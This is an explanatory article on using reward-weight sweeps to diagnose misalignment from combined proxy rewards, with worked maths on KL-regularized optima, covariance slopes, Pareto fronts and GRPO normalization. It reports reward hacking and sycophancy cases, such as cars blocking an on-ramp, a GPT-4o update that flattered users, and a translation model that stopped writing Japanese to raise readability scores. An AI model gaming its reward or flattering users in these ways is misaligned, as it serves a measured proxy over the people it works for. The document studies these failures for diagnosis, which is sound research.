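# Varying the Weights of a Combined Proxy Reward to Diagnose Misalignment

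## Combined proxy rewards and what changing their weights can reveal

Developers often train an AI system on a weighted sum of several measurable rewards, which stands in for a goal that is hard to measure directly. Sometimes the trained system scores high on this sum but still does the job badly. Developers can look for the cause by changing the weights, training again, and checking how the system's behavior changes. If an assistant gives curt, careless answers, and halving the weight on brevity makes them careful, the brevity reward is a likely cause. If the answers stay as careless as before, the cause is probably something else, though the change in weight may also have been too small to matter.

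### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring what it does. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. The return is the total reward over a whole run, often with later rewards discounted. Because the return usually depends partly on chance, training tries to raise the expected return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$.

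For a language model, the policy is the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes how such a model is trained. The developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses using reward signals, and update it to make the higher-rated responses more likely. The developers' wishes affect this training only through the ratings. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a perfect optimizer inherits the flaws of its metric.

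Designers train on a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for the one they care about, mostly because nobody can compute the real goal at every training step. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties like truthfulness have no simple algorithmic definition. A video site, for example, may want its users to be better off for having visited, but measure clicks and minutes watched instead.

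Most goals also have several parts. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues' list includes progress toward the destination, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Whoever designs the reward has to combine these into one number.

### The weighted sum

The usual way to do so is to add the parts up:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

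Each $r_i$ is a component, a separate reward or penalty for something such as correctness or length. Each $w_i$ is a written weight, the coefficient the designer puts in the formula, which can be quite different from the component's actual influence on learning. The sum $R$ is the combined proxy reward. This form is less restrictive than it looks because each component can itself be a complicated, non-linear function of the situation, as MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) note in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In one of their test problems, a simulated lunar lander, the combined reward adds a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and for using the engines, and smaller rewards for staying upright, slowing down and approaching the pad.

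An assistant might be rewarded for correctness, brevity and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. It can give one of two answers to a question. The first is correct but rather long, and scores 1 for correctness, 0.4 for brevity and 0.5 for approval. The second is wrong but short and charming, and scores 0, 0.9 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the correct answer gets a combined reward of 0.78 and the wrong one gets 0.36. If the weights change to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the rewards become 0.56 and 0.72, so training pushes toward the wrong answer even though the answers and their component scores haven't changed.

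### High score, poor outcome

To tell whether training went wrong, the developers need a measure of the goal that is not part of the reward. For the assistant, this outside measure might come from a panel of experts who judge whether the user's problem was solved in a sample of conversations. It stops being an outside measure if anyone trains on it. Misalignment here means that a system scores high on the proxy and poorly on the outside measure. A system that scores low on both has failed to learn, which is a different problem.

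Reward hacking is a closely related idea. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term for cases where optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They define a pair of rewards as hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, so that a move from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

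$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

This is a very demanding standard. If every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Practically every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense. The result shows that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but not that training will find it.

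A later definition of reward hacking, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), is closer to what designers experience. People pick a proxy because it seems to go along with the goal in the behaviour they have seen or can imagine. The definition therefore starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate positively over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

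In their traffic example, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained cars on average speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left the cars on the ramp stuck. The true reward, the negative of total commute time, fell from about −2,280 under the human-like base policy to about −57,400.

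The correlation had been real, but it didn't extend to behaviour that no human driver would have shown. Similarly, a set of weights that ranks old responses sensibly may still reward terrible behaviour that the system has not yet tried. Rescoring old responses with new weights takes little compute, but it can't reveal what a system would learn under those weights.

Misalignment as defined here is slightly broader than reward hacking in this last sense, because it includes cases where training improves an assistant a little but leaves it much worse than its proxy score suggests. Such an assistant might be better than it was before training, but the gap is still worth diagnosing.

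### Four ways for a proxy to be wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes agents trained on nine deliberately flawed rewards and sorts such flaws into three kinds. Adding a fourth is helpful.

*Misweighting* means that the proxy has the right components in the wrong proportions. If a city wants short commutes and also less hard acceleration, because of emissions, then a reward that includes both but puts too little weight on acceleration is misweighted. Some misweighting is harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true values of cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy correctly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, since 2.5 is more than 2. If the kitchen's true value were 3, the same ranking would be wrong.

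The second kind is *the wrong measure of the right concept*, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification, such as using average speed in place of commute time or a thumbs-up in place of actual help. In the third kind, *too narrow a scope*, the measure is fine but is applied to only some of the relevant cases. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on its highways may push traffic onto local streets.

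The fourth is *a missing component*, where the reward leaves out something the designer cares about. Pan and colleagues give the example of a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost, which they classify as an ontological error. It is listed separately here because changing the weights can correct a misweighting but can't add something the formula doesn't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give some mathematical support for this point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing the proxy for long enough makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community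 well-being, but reward only two of the four. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two they pick.

The theorem applies to any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it covers. A weighted sum with positive weights is such a proxy, so within this model, no choice of positive weights for the included components protects the designer in the long run. Stopping optimization early might, as might limits on how bad the neglected attributes can get.

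### Dominance and fault

Changing the weights can provide evidence about which component dominates learning and whether that dominance causes the bad outcome. It is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

A dominant component is the one that accounts for most of the learning signal, or most of the agent's choices, at a given stage of training. The size of a component's reward is a poor guide to its dominance. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a component that contributes a large value, but nearly the same value whatever the agent does, so removing it hardly changes the agent's decisions. Something similar could happen to the assistant on easy questions. If almost every response is correct, correctness supplies most of the score but barely distinguishes one response from another, so brevity and approval determine which responses training favours.

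When developers find that one component dominates the combined reward, the weights may still be right. Correctness should dominate in an assistant that answers questions about tax law. Knox and colleagues discuss a car whose true goal includes both saving fuel and avoiding collisions. If the weights are right, the penalty for collisions will far outweigh the savings on fuel.

A component can also do damage without dominating. Approval might have little influence on whether the assistant gets its facts right but still train it to agree with users whenever the facts are unclear. Some failures have little to do with the reward. MacGlashan and colleagues list other possible causes, including inputs that leave out needed information, too little exploration, a network that is too small, and differences between the training and testing environments.

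Evidence of fault therefore has to involve the outside measure. Changing a weight has to improve the outcome for the reason proposed, not just change the behaviour. An experiment on satellite scheduling shows why both the outcome and the reason need checking. In *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, Li (2026) trained an agent to divide bandwidth among 19 beams, using a reward with five components for throughput, outages, switching, queue overflow and fairness. Li moved each weight up or down by 20% with the other four fixed, trained for 50,000 steps (a tenth of a full run), and measured throughput. Raising the switching penalty by 20% unexpectedly increased throughput by 157 megabits per second in one traffic pattern and 130 in another.

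Li calls this kind of test a "practical diagnostic tool", and it did find a weight with a surprisingly large effect on throughput. But throughput is one of the proxy's five components, so the test shows how the weights affect one part of the proxy and does not show whether the network as a whole served its users better. The two large figures are also the best results from three rounds of probing, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat.

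### Where the method comes from

The method of changing weights to diagnose misalignment has no founding paper or settled name. Researchers in four fields developed its parts, mostly for other purposes.

One is reward design, where designers routinely change weights. Knox and colleagues asked autonomous-driving researchers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written down a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or components by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues wrote that judging a reward by the behaviour it produces "has not been distilled into a specific process". In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in experiments that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so weights that look right may be right only for that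 setup.

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps goals separate for as long as possible, supplies much of the mathematics and also criticizes the habit of repeatedly adjusting weights and retraining. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this cycle "a semi-blind manual process". The designer sees only a few of the possible weightings and may stop at the first tolerable one, even if it is far from the best. The guide also warns that weights don't translate simply into results. For example, doubling the weight on a power station's output won't necessarily double that output.

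Sensitivity, an idea from statistics, here means how much a stated outcome changes when a weight changes. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) describes sensitivity analysis as the study of how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. It distinguishes local methods, which in the simplest case take a derivative at one point, from global methods, which vary the inputs together over their whole range. Li's 20% changes are close to a local method and can miss cases where two weights matter only in combination.

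Combined rewards are now common in language model training. *GDPO* (2026) trains models on combinations such as accuracy with a length limit, and examines the effects of different weights. *MENTOR* (2025), on teaching models to use tools, describes monitoring each reward component during training and adjusting the weights when one component becomes "overly dominant" and suppresses the others. It then varies each of its three weights separately to check the final values.

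Several of these papers include a weight sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in the reward weights. Researchers usually run one to defend weights they already like. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes case reports about rare diseases, does this carefully, starting every run from the same checkpoint and using the same data, training budget and evaluation. Across four weightings that kept all six components, the average score ranged only from 70.65 to 71.68. Removing the component tied to the source article's identifier and rescaling the other weights lowered the average to 69.83. The one-point spread across the six-component weightings supports keeping the default weights. It also suggests that the balance among these components, at least within the range tested, is not the first place to look for the cause of a bad report.

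## How the best policy changes when a weight changes

A designer may raise a weight by a tenth and see no change in behaviour, then raise it by another tenth and get a completely different system. Both results are normal. If training always finds the policy with the highest combined reward, the designer can work out when each will happen. Real training often falls short of that, but the idealized case still explains a lot about weight tests, including how a test that changes a weight only slightly can miss a serious problem.

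### The best achievable return

Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on component $i$. The policy's combined return is then

$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + w_2 J_2(\pi) + \dots + w_k J_k(\pi)$$

For any one policy the component returns are fixed numbers, so a graph of its combined return against one of the weights is a straight line. At each setting of the weights, the best the designer can hope for is the highest of these lines:

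$$V(w) = \max_{\pi} J_w(\pi)$$

The curve of best returns is made of the highest parts of straight lines, so it is convex, meaning it can only bend upward. For any two settings of the weights, the policy that is best halfway between them has a return there equal to the average of its returns at the two ends. At each end, the best policy's return is at least as high as this policy's. So the best return at the halfway setting is at most the average of the best returns at the two ends.

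With linear weights and a finite number of states and actions, there is always a best policy that takes the same action whenever it reaches a given state, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. Only finitely many such policies exist, so $V$ consists of finitely many straight pieces. An agent with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, can have infinitely many candidate policies, and $V$ may then be a smooth curve.

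Along a straight piece the best policy stays the same. Raising $w_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ therefore adds $\delta$ times that policy's return on component $i$, so the slope is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_i} = J_i(\pi^*_w)$$

where $\pi^*_w$ is the best policy at the current weights. Roijers and colleagues use the example of a mining company whose weights are the market prices of different minerals. If the price of one mineral goes up by a dollar per kilo, the best achievable revenue goes up by a dollar for every kilo of it that the current plan produces. At a switching point, where two policies tie, the slope jumps from one policy's return to the other's.

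The slope of a convex curve never falls, so if a designer raises one weight and leaves the others alone, the best policy's return on that component can't go down. This provides a check on training. If the designer raises the weight on brevity and the new assistant is less brief, at least one of the two training runs failed to find the best policy, or the measurements were too noisy.

The weighted total of the other components can't rise, but an individual component might, so it was possible for a heavier switching penalty to increase throughput in the satellite experiment. The outside measure isn't in the sum, so it can move in either direction.

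### Three policies and two switches

Suppose an assistant's reward is $R = a + w \cdot b$, where $a$ is correctness and $b$ is brevity, and only three policies are available.

| Policy | Correctness $a$ | Brevity $b$ | Outside measure | Combined return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | $0.80 + 0.30w$ |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | $0.70 + 0.60w$ |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.25 | $0.30 + 1.00w$ |

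Policies 1 and 2 tie when $0.80 + 0.30w = 0.70 + 0.60w$, which gives $w = 1/3$. Policies 2 and 3 tie at $w = 1$. Policy 1 is therefore best for weights below 1/3, policy 2 between 1/3 and 1, and policy 3 above 1. As the weight rises through these ranges, the best policy's score on the outside measure falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and then to 0.25.

Doubling the brevity weight from 0.4 to 0.8 has no effect on brevity, but doubling it from 0.6 to 1.2 raises brevity from 0.60 to 1.00, so designers can't expect outcomes to scale with weights, as Hayes and colleagues warned.

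Suppose the designer is using $w = 0.9$ and wants to know whether the brevity reward is dangerous. Changing the weight by 5% in either direction gives 0.855 and 0.945, and policy 2 remains best at both. Changing it by 20% gives 0.72 and 1.08. Policy 2 is still best at 0.72, but at 1.08 policy 3 becomes best and the outside measure falls by 0.50.

The combined reward does not show this loss. Both policies earn 1.30 at $w = 1$, so the best achievable return does not jump at the switch, and only its slope changes, from 0.60 to 1.00. At $w = 1.08$, policy 3 earns 1.38 and policy 2 earns 1.348, so switching to policy 3 adds 0.032 of proxy reward but reduces the assistant's value on the outside measure by two thirds.

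In this example, the local sensitivity of the outside measure to $w$ is zero everywhere except at the two switches, where the derivative doesn't exist. A global analysis over the range from 0.5 to 1.5 shows that the measure is 0.75 in half the range and 0.25 in the other half. A 20% change can also be too small to reveal the problem. Starting from $w = 0.8$, a 20% increase reaches only 0.96 and misses the collapse. A weight change that has no effect therefore rules out a problem with the component only over the range the designer tried.

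Training noise matters more close to a switch. At $w = 0.95$, policy 2 earns 1.27 and policy 3 earns 1.25, so an imperfect optimizer could easily settle on either. Repeated runs with identical weights might produce some good assistants and some terrible ones, even though their combined rewards are similar.

Anyone who knows the component returns of every policy can calculate exactly the weights at which the best policy changes, while testing a coarse grid of weights only narrows each one to a range. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) compares the two approaches in a model of a patient who can be healthy, sick or dead. The conventional grid analysis placed a cost-effectiveness boundary between 0.7 and 0.8, and the exact calculation put it very close to 0.7.

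Nobody has a full list of policies for a language model, but convexity can still reduce the number of runs. *SURF* (2026) describes Optimistic Linear Support, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose the next weights. In the example, runs at $w = 0$ and $w = 2$ would find policies 1 and 3, whose lines cross at about 0.71. A run there would find policy 2, whose line crosses the other two at 1/3 and 1. If runs at those weights find nothing better, convexity rules out any further improvement between 0 and 2. This assumes that every run finds the true best policy.

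### Ratios, and the penalty for drifting

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's combined return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, the rewards $a + 0.9b$ and $10a + 9b$ have the same best policy. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a reward with $k$ components has only $k - 1$ independent weights. This is why the example could fix the weight on correctness at 1, and why researchers often require weights to sum to 1.

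This stops being true when the training objective includes something the designer did not rescale. Language-model training often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is a response to a given prompt. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model often gives responses that the starting model would rarely give. Training then aims to maximize

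$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R_w(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Doubling all the reward weights now has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. In other words, $\beta$ acts as another weight, attached to staying close to the starting model, and what matters is the ratio of each $w_i$ to $\beta$.

This affects how designers should run weight tests. Raising one weight and leaving everything else alone changes one ratio. If the designer then rescales all the weights to sum to 1 again, the test also weakens every other component relative to the penalty. Normalizing rewards during training can change their scale relative to $\beta$ too.

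Two setups with the same theoretical optimum can still give different results in practice. Some developers periodically replace the reference model in the penalty with the latest version of the model being trained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that optimizing fully against $k$ successive references should give the same policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In experiments, the two approaches matched on the learned reward, but replacing the reference achieved a significantly higher true reward. The formulas below describe only the policy that training would reach if it fully succeeded.

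### The slope of the outside measure

Take the simplest case, in which the model writes a whole response and then receives its reward. The best policy under the KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R_w(y)/\beta}}{Z_w}, \qquad Z_w = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{R_w(y)/\beta}$$

It starts with the original model's probabilities, multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z_w$ so that they add up to 1. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) rewrites the objective for any policy $\mu$ as

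$$\beta \log Z_w - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\mu$. The second is zero when $\mu = \pi_w$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimum. (Some papers, including that one, use $\beta$ for the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used here, so a larger value there means a weaker penalty.)

The best achievable value, $\beta \log Z_w$, is a smoothed version of the maximum in the previous example. Like that maximum, it is convex in the weights, and its slope with respect to each weight is the average of the corresponding reward component under the best policy for those weights.

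Let $T(y)$ be the outside measure for response $y$. To find how its average changes with a weight, start from the logarithm of the policy:

$$\log \pi_w(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + \frac{R_w(y)}{\beta} - \log Z_w$$

Then differentiate with respect to $w_i$. The starting model doesn't depend on the weights, so the first term disappears. The second becomes $r_i(y)/\beta$, and the third becomes the average of $r_i$ under the current policy, again divided by $\beta$:

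$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_w(y)}{\partial w_i} = \frac{r_i(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r_i]}{\beta}$$

So responses that score above average on component $i$ become more likely, and those below average become less likely. Multiplying both sides by $\pi_w(y)\,T(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[T]}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(T, r_i)}{\beta}$$

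Raising a component's weight improves the outside measure, at least at first, if responses that score well on that component also tend to score well on the outside measure. With many prompts, the slope of the outside measure with respect to the weight is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Pooling responses across prompts could be misleading, because easy questions may get short, correct answers even if shortening any particular answer makes it worse.

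A component that gives every response the same large score has no influence here either, since its covariance with everything is zero. Replacing $T$ with another component, $r_j$, shows that the components' effects on each other are symmetric. For example, average correctness changes with the weight on brevity at the same rate as average brevity changes with the weight on correctness.

Tasks with several steps need a correction because part of the return depends on chance events that the policy doesn't control. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this correction for a closely related objective that rewards randomness in the policy. Their formula replaces raw returns with sums of advantages, where an advantage is how much better an action does than the policy's average in the same situation. The outside measure can be included in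 this formula as a component with a weight of zero.

### A worked example with four responses

Suppose the current model gives four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and $\beta = 0.1$. Only the first two earn the component reward. All but the second are good according to the outside measure. The last column shows the probabilities after the designer raises the component's weight by 0.1.

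| Response | Component $r$ | Outside measure $T$ | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.134 |

The average of $r$ is 0.5, the average of $T$ is 0.75 and the average of their product is 0.25. The covariance is therefore $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.75 = -0.125$, and dividing by 0.1 gives a slope of −1.25. At this slope, raising the weight by 0.1 should lower the outside measure by 0.125.

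The exact effect is slightly smaller. The increase multiplies the relative probability of the first two responses by $e^{0.1/0.1} = e$, about 2.718. After rescaling, each has a probability of 0.366, and the average outside measure falls by 0.116 to $0.366 + 0.134 + 0.134 = 0.634$. The calculation uses only the current model's responses, so we can estimate the slope from stored outputs without new training.

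The prediction gets much worse for larger changes. If the weight goes up by 0.4, the slope predicts that the outside measure will fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.241. The measure can't drop below 0.5 here because half the responses that earn the component reward are good. What counts as a large change depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, even an increase of 0.1 would move almost all the probability to the first two responses.

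The slope can also underestimate the damage. Suppose one response in a thousand exploits the component, scoring 1 on it and 0 on the outside measure, while every other response scores 0 on the component and 1 on the outside measure. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope is only about −0.01, but raising the weight by 1 multiplies the probability of an exploit relative to other responses by about 22,000. Exploits then make up 96% of responses.

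*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same problem for models that agree with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimization, agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, though the effect is tiny if the starting model almost always or almost never agrees. Under stronger optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction expected from the averages. The exact formula, which holds for changes of any size, replaces the reward with its exponential, so rare responses with high rewards can dominate it.

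### From slopes back to switches

With a KL penalty, the best policy changes gradually as a weight changes, instead of switching suddenly as in the earlier example, though the change can still be very steep. To compare this with the earlier example, we can treat its three policies as three possible responses to a prompt, equally likely under the starting model. The table shows the average outside measure at the original brevity weight and after increasing that weight by 5% and 20%.

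| Penalty | $w = 0.90$ | $w = 0.945$ | $w = 1.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.741 | 0.700 | 0.270 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.574 | 0.550 | 0.475 |

With a penalty, the 5% test does detect a decline, but of only 0.041 or 0.024, so the designer would need a precise outside measure to notice it. The stronger penalty softens the collapse but gives a worse result at the original weight, because it keeps the model closer to a starting model that gives bad responses a third of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward among those the starting model can produce. The sudden switches then return.

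The scale of the weights matters even when their ratio stays the same. In the same example, at $w = 0.90$ and $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the weights on both correctness and brevity raises the outside measure from 0.574 to 0.600.

Covariances also help predict what happens during training with fixed weights. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that a small training step improves a component if its covariance with the combined score is positive, and makes it worse if the covariance is negative. For a weighted sum, this covariance is

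$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R_w) = \sum_j w_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

A large weight on an easy component can therefore make a harder one deteriorate if the two conflict in the model's current responses.

Lu and Jiang tested this by training small language models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With ordinary linear weights, one model's accuracy ended 0.149 below its peak. When they raised a component's weight whenever a related covariance fell below a target, the drop shrank to 0.101, so most of it remained. This is better evidence than a correlation would be, because they intervened on the weights.

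The results also depended heavily on the model. Nearly all the weighting methods tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, while most methods improved all three on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The covariance depends on the model's current responses, so its sign can change during training, and a component that helps early on may do harm later at the same weight.

### Compromises that linear weights can't reach

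Some good policies are not the best choice at any setting of the weights. A graph helps show this, with correctness on the horizontal axis, brevity on the vertical axis, and a dot for each of the three policies. Policy 1 is low on the right, policy 3 is high on the left, and policy 2 is between them. If a ruler sloping down from left to right starts above and to the right of all the dots and slides toward the bottom left corner without turning, the first dot it touches is the best policy.

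A small weight on brevity makes the ruler nearly upright, so it touches policy 1 first, and a large weight makes it nearly level, so it touches policy 3 first. At $w = 1$, the ruler touches policies 2 and 3 at the same time.

Suppose a fourth policy has a correctness of 0.50, a brevity of 0.75 and an outside measure of 0.85, the highest of the four. No other policy matches it on both components, so it is a genuine compromise. But its dot lies slightly below the straight line between policies 2 and 3, so the ruler always hits one of those two first. Policy 4 earns more than policy 2 only if $w$ is above 1.33, and more than policy 3 only if $w$ is below 0.8. No weight meets both conditions, so a sweep would miss policy 4 no matter how many weights it included. The designer might then decide that the reward needs a new component, when combining the same two in another way would have been enough.

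The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats on one component while at least matching on the rest. All four policies here are on it. Weighted sums can reach every part of a front only if it has no dents, as Das and Dennis (1997) explain in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. They also point out that even without dents, evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced results, because each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope, and those points need not be evenly spaced. If the front is a quarter circle, raising $w$ from 0 to 1 moves the best policy along half of it, while raising $w$ from 9 to 10 moves it along less than 1%.

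Choosing at random between policies can fill in a dent in the front. Roijers and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues both explain that mixtures of the policies that linear weights can find are enough to match or beat everything else on the front. For example, an assistant that follows policy 2 half the time and policy 3 the other half averages 0.50 for correctness and 0.80 for brevity, which beats policy 4 on the proxy. But it averages only 0.50 on the outside measure, compared with 0.85 for policy 4. Both surveys mention medical treatment as a case where random choice may be unacceptable.

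Weights are a poor way to choose a mixture. At $w = 1$, every mixture of policies 2 and 3 earns the same combined return, but if the weight is even slightly higher or lower, a single policy is best. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that linear weights can reach the whole Pareto front if policies can act randomly, but sometimes give designers little control over which point on it they get. A KL penalty picks out one mixture, but which one depends partly on $\beta$ and the starting model.

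A non-linear combination can select policy 4 directly. The Tchebycheff method, which Roijers and colleagues also describe, compares each policy with an ideal point and penalizes it mainly for its largest weighted shortfall. In the example, the ideal point consists of the best available scores, 0.80 for correctness and 1.00 for brevity. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls of the four policies are 0.70, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, so policy 4 ranks first.

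The drawback of non-linear scores is that they don't add up over time, as standard reinforcement learning methods require. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trouble this caused in PPO, a common training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. One attempted fix made the learning signal too noisy for those limits to control.

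## Why a written weight differs from a component's influence on learning

The formulas so far describe where training should end up. Training itself consists of many small updates computed from the component scores, and the algorithm usually rescales those scores along the way. As a result, a component's actual influence on learning, called its effective weight, can differ from its written weight. If a designer writes 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, correctness can end up with far more than nine times the influence of brevity, or with none. A designer who doesn't know the effective weight can't tell whether halving the written weight was a large change or a trivial one.

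### From scores to an update

Many developers train language models with GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for one implementation, sets out the steps. For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs. Each reward function scores every output, and the trainer adds up the scores using the designer's weights, so output $j$ gets a total $R_j$. The trainer then compares each total with the others in the group to get the output's advantage:

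$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The update makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, usually with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO uses the group's average reward to estimate how well the model should do on a prompt, whereas some other algorithms train a second network to predict this.

Subtracting the average removes whatever the outputs have in common. Suppose the assistant gives four answers to an easy question, and the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity.

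| Output | Correctness | Brevity | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.94 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.34 |

Correctness supplies about 95% of the average total and has no effect on the advantages. Brevity determines all of them.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a change in weight. If the designer cuts the brevity weight from 0.1 to 0.01, the differences between the totals become ten times smaller, but so does their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. On prompts like this one, a sweep over the brevity weight changes almost nothing until the weight gets extremely close to zero.

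For the same reason, doubling every weight does not change GRPO's advantages. In the idealized objective with a KL penalty, doubling the weights has the same effect as halving $\beta$. GRPO's normalization cancels that effect, so a designer who wants to weaken the penalty has to change $\beta$ itself.

### A component's share of the signal

When several components vary within a group, we can ask how much of the variation in the total comes from each. A natural measure is

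$$s_k = \frac{w_k \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

with the covariance and variance taken over the outputs for one prompt. The shares add up to 1, because the weighted components add up to $R$. If the components are uncorrelated, each share is proportional to $w_k^2\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation.

Suppose two uncorrelated components have equal weights and standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.3. Their variances are 2.25 and 0.09, so they contribute 96% and 4% of the combined reward's variance. The first component's standard deviation is five times the second's, which makes its share of the variance twenty-five times as large.

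A component with a 4% share still has some influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) derives the correlation between a component and the GRPO advantage. The component's share is this correlation multiplied by $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. In this example the correlations are 0.98 for the first component and 0.20 for the second. Training therefore still tends to favour outputs that do well on the second component, but it will usually favour the first when the two conflict.

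Ichihara and colleagues saw this happen when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese using two sensible rewards with equal written weights, one for accuracy and one for readability. In their training curves, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores throughout. One model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. An AI judge that played no part in training preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

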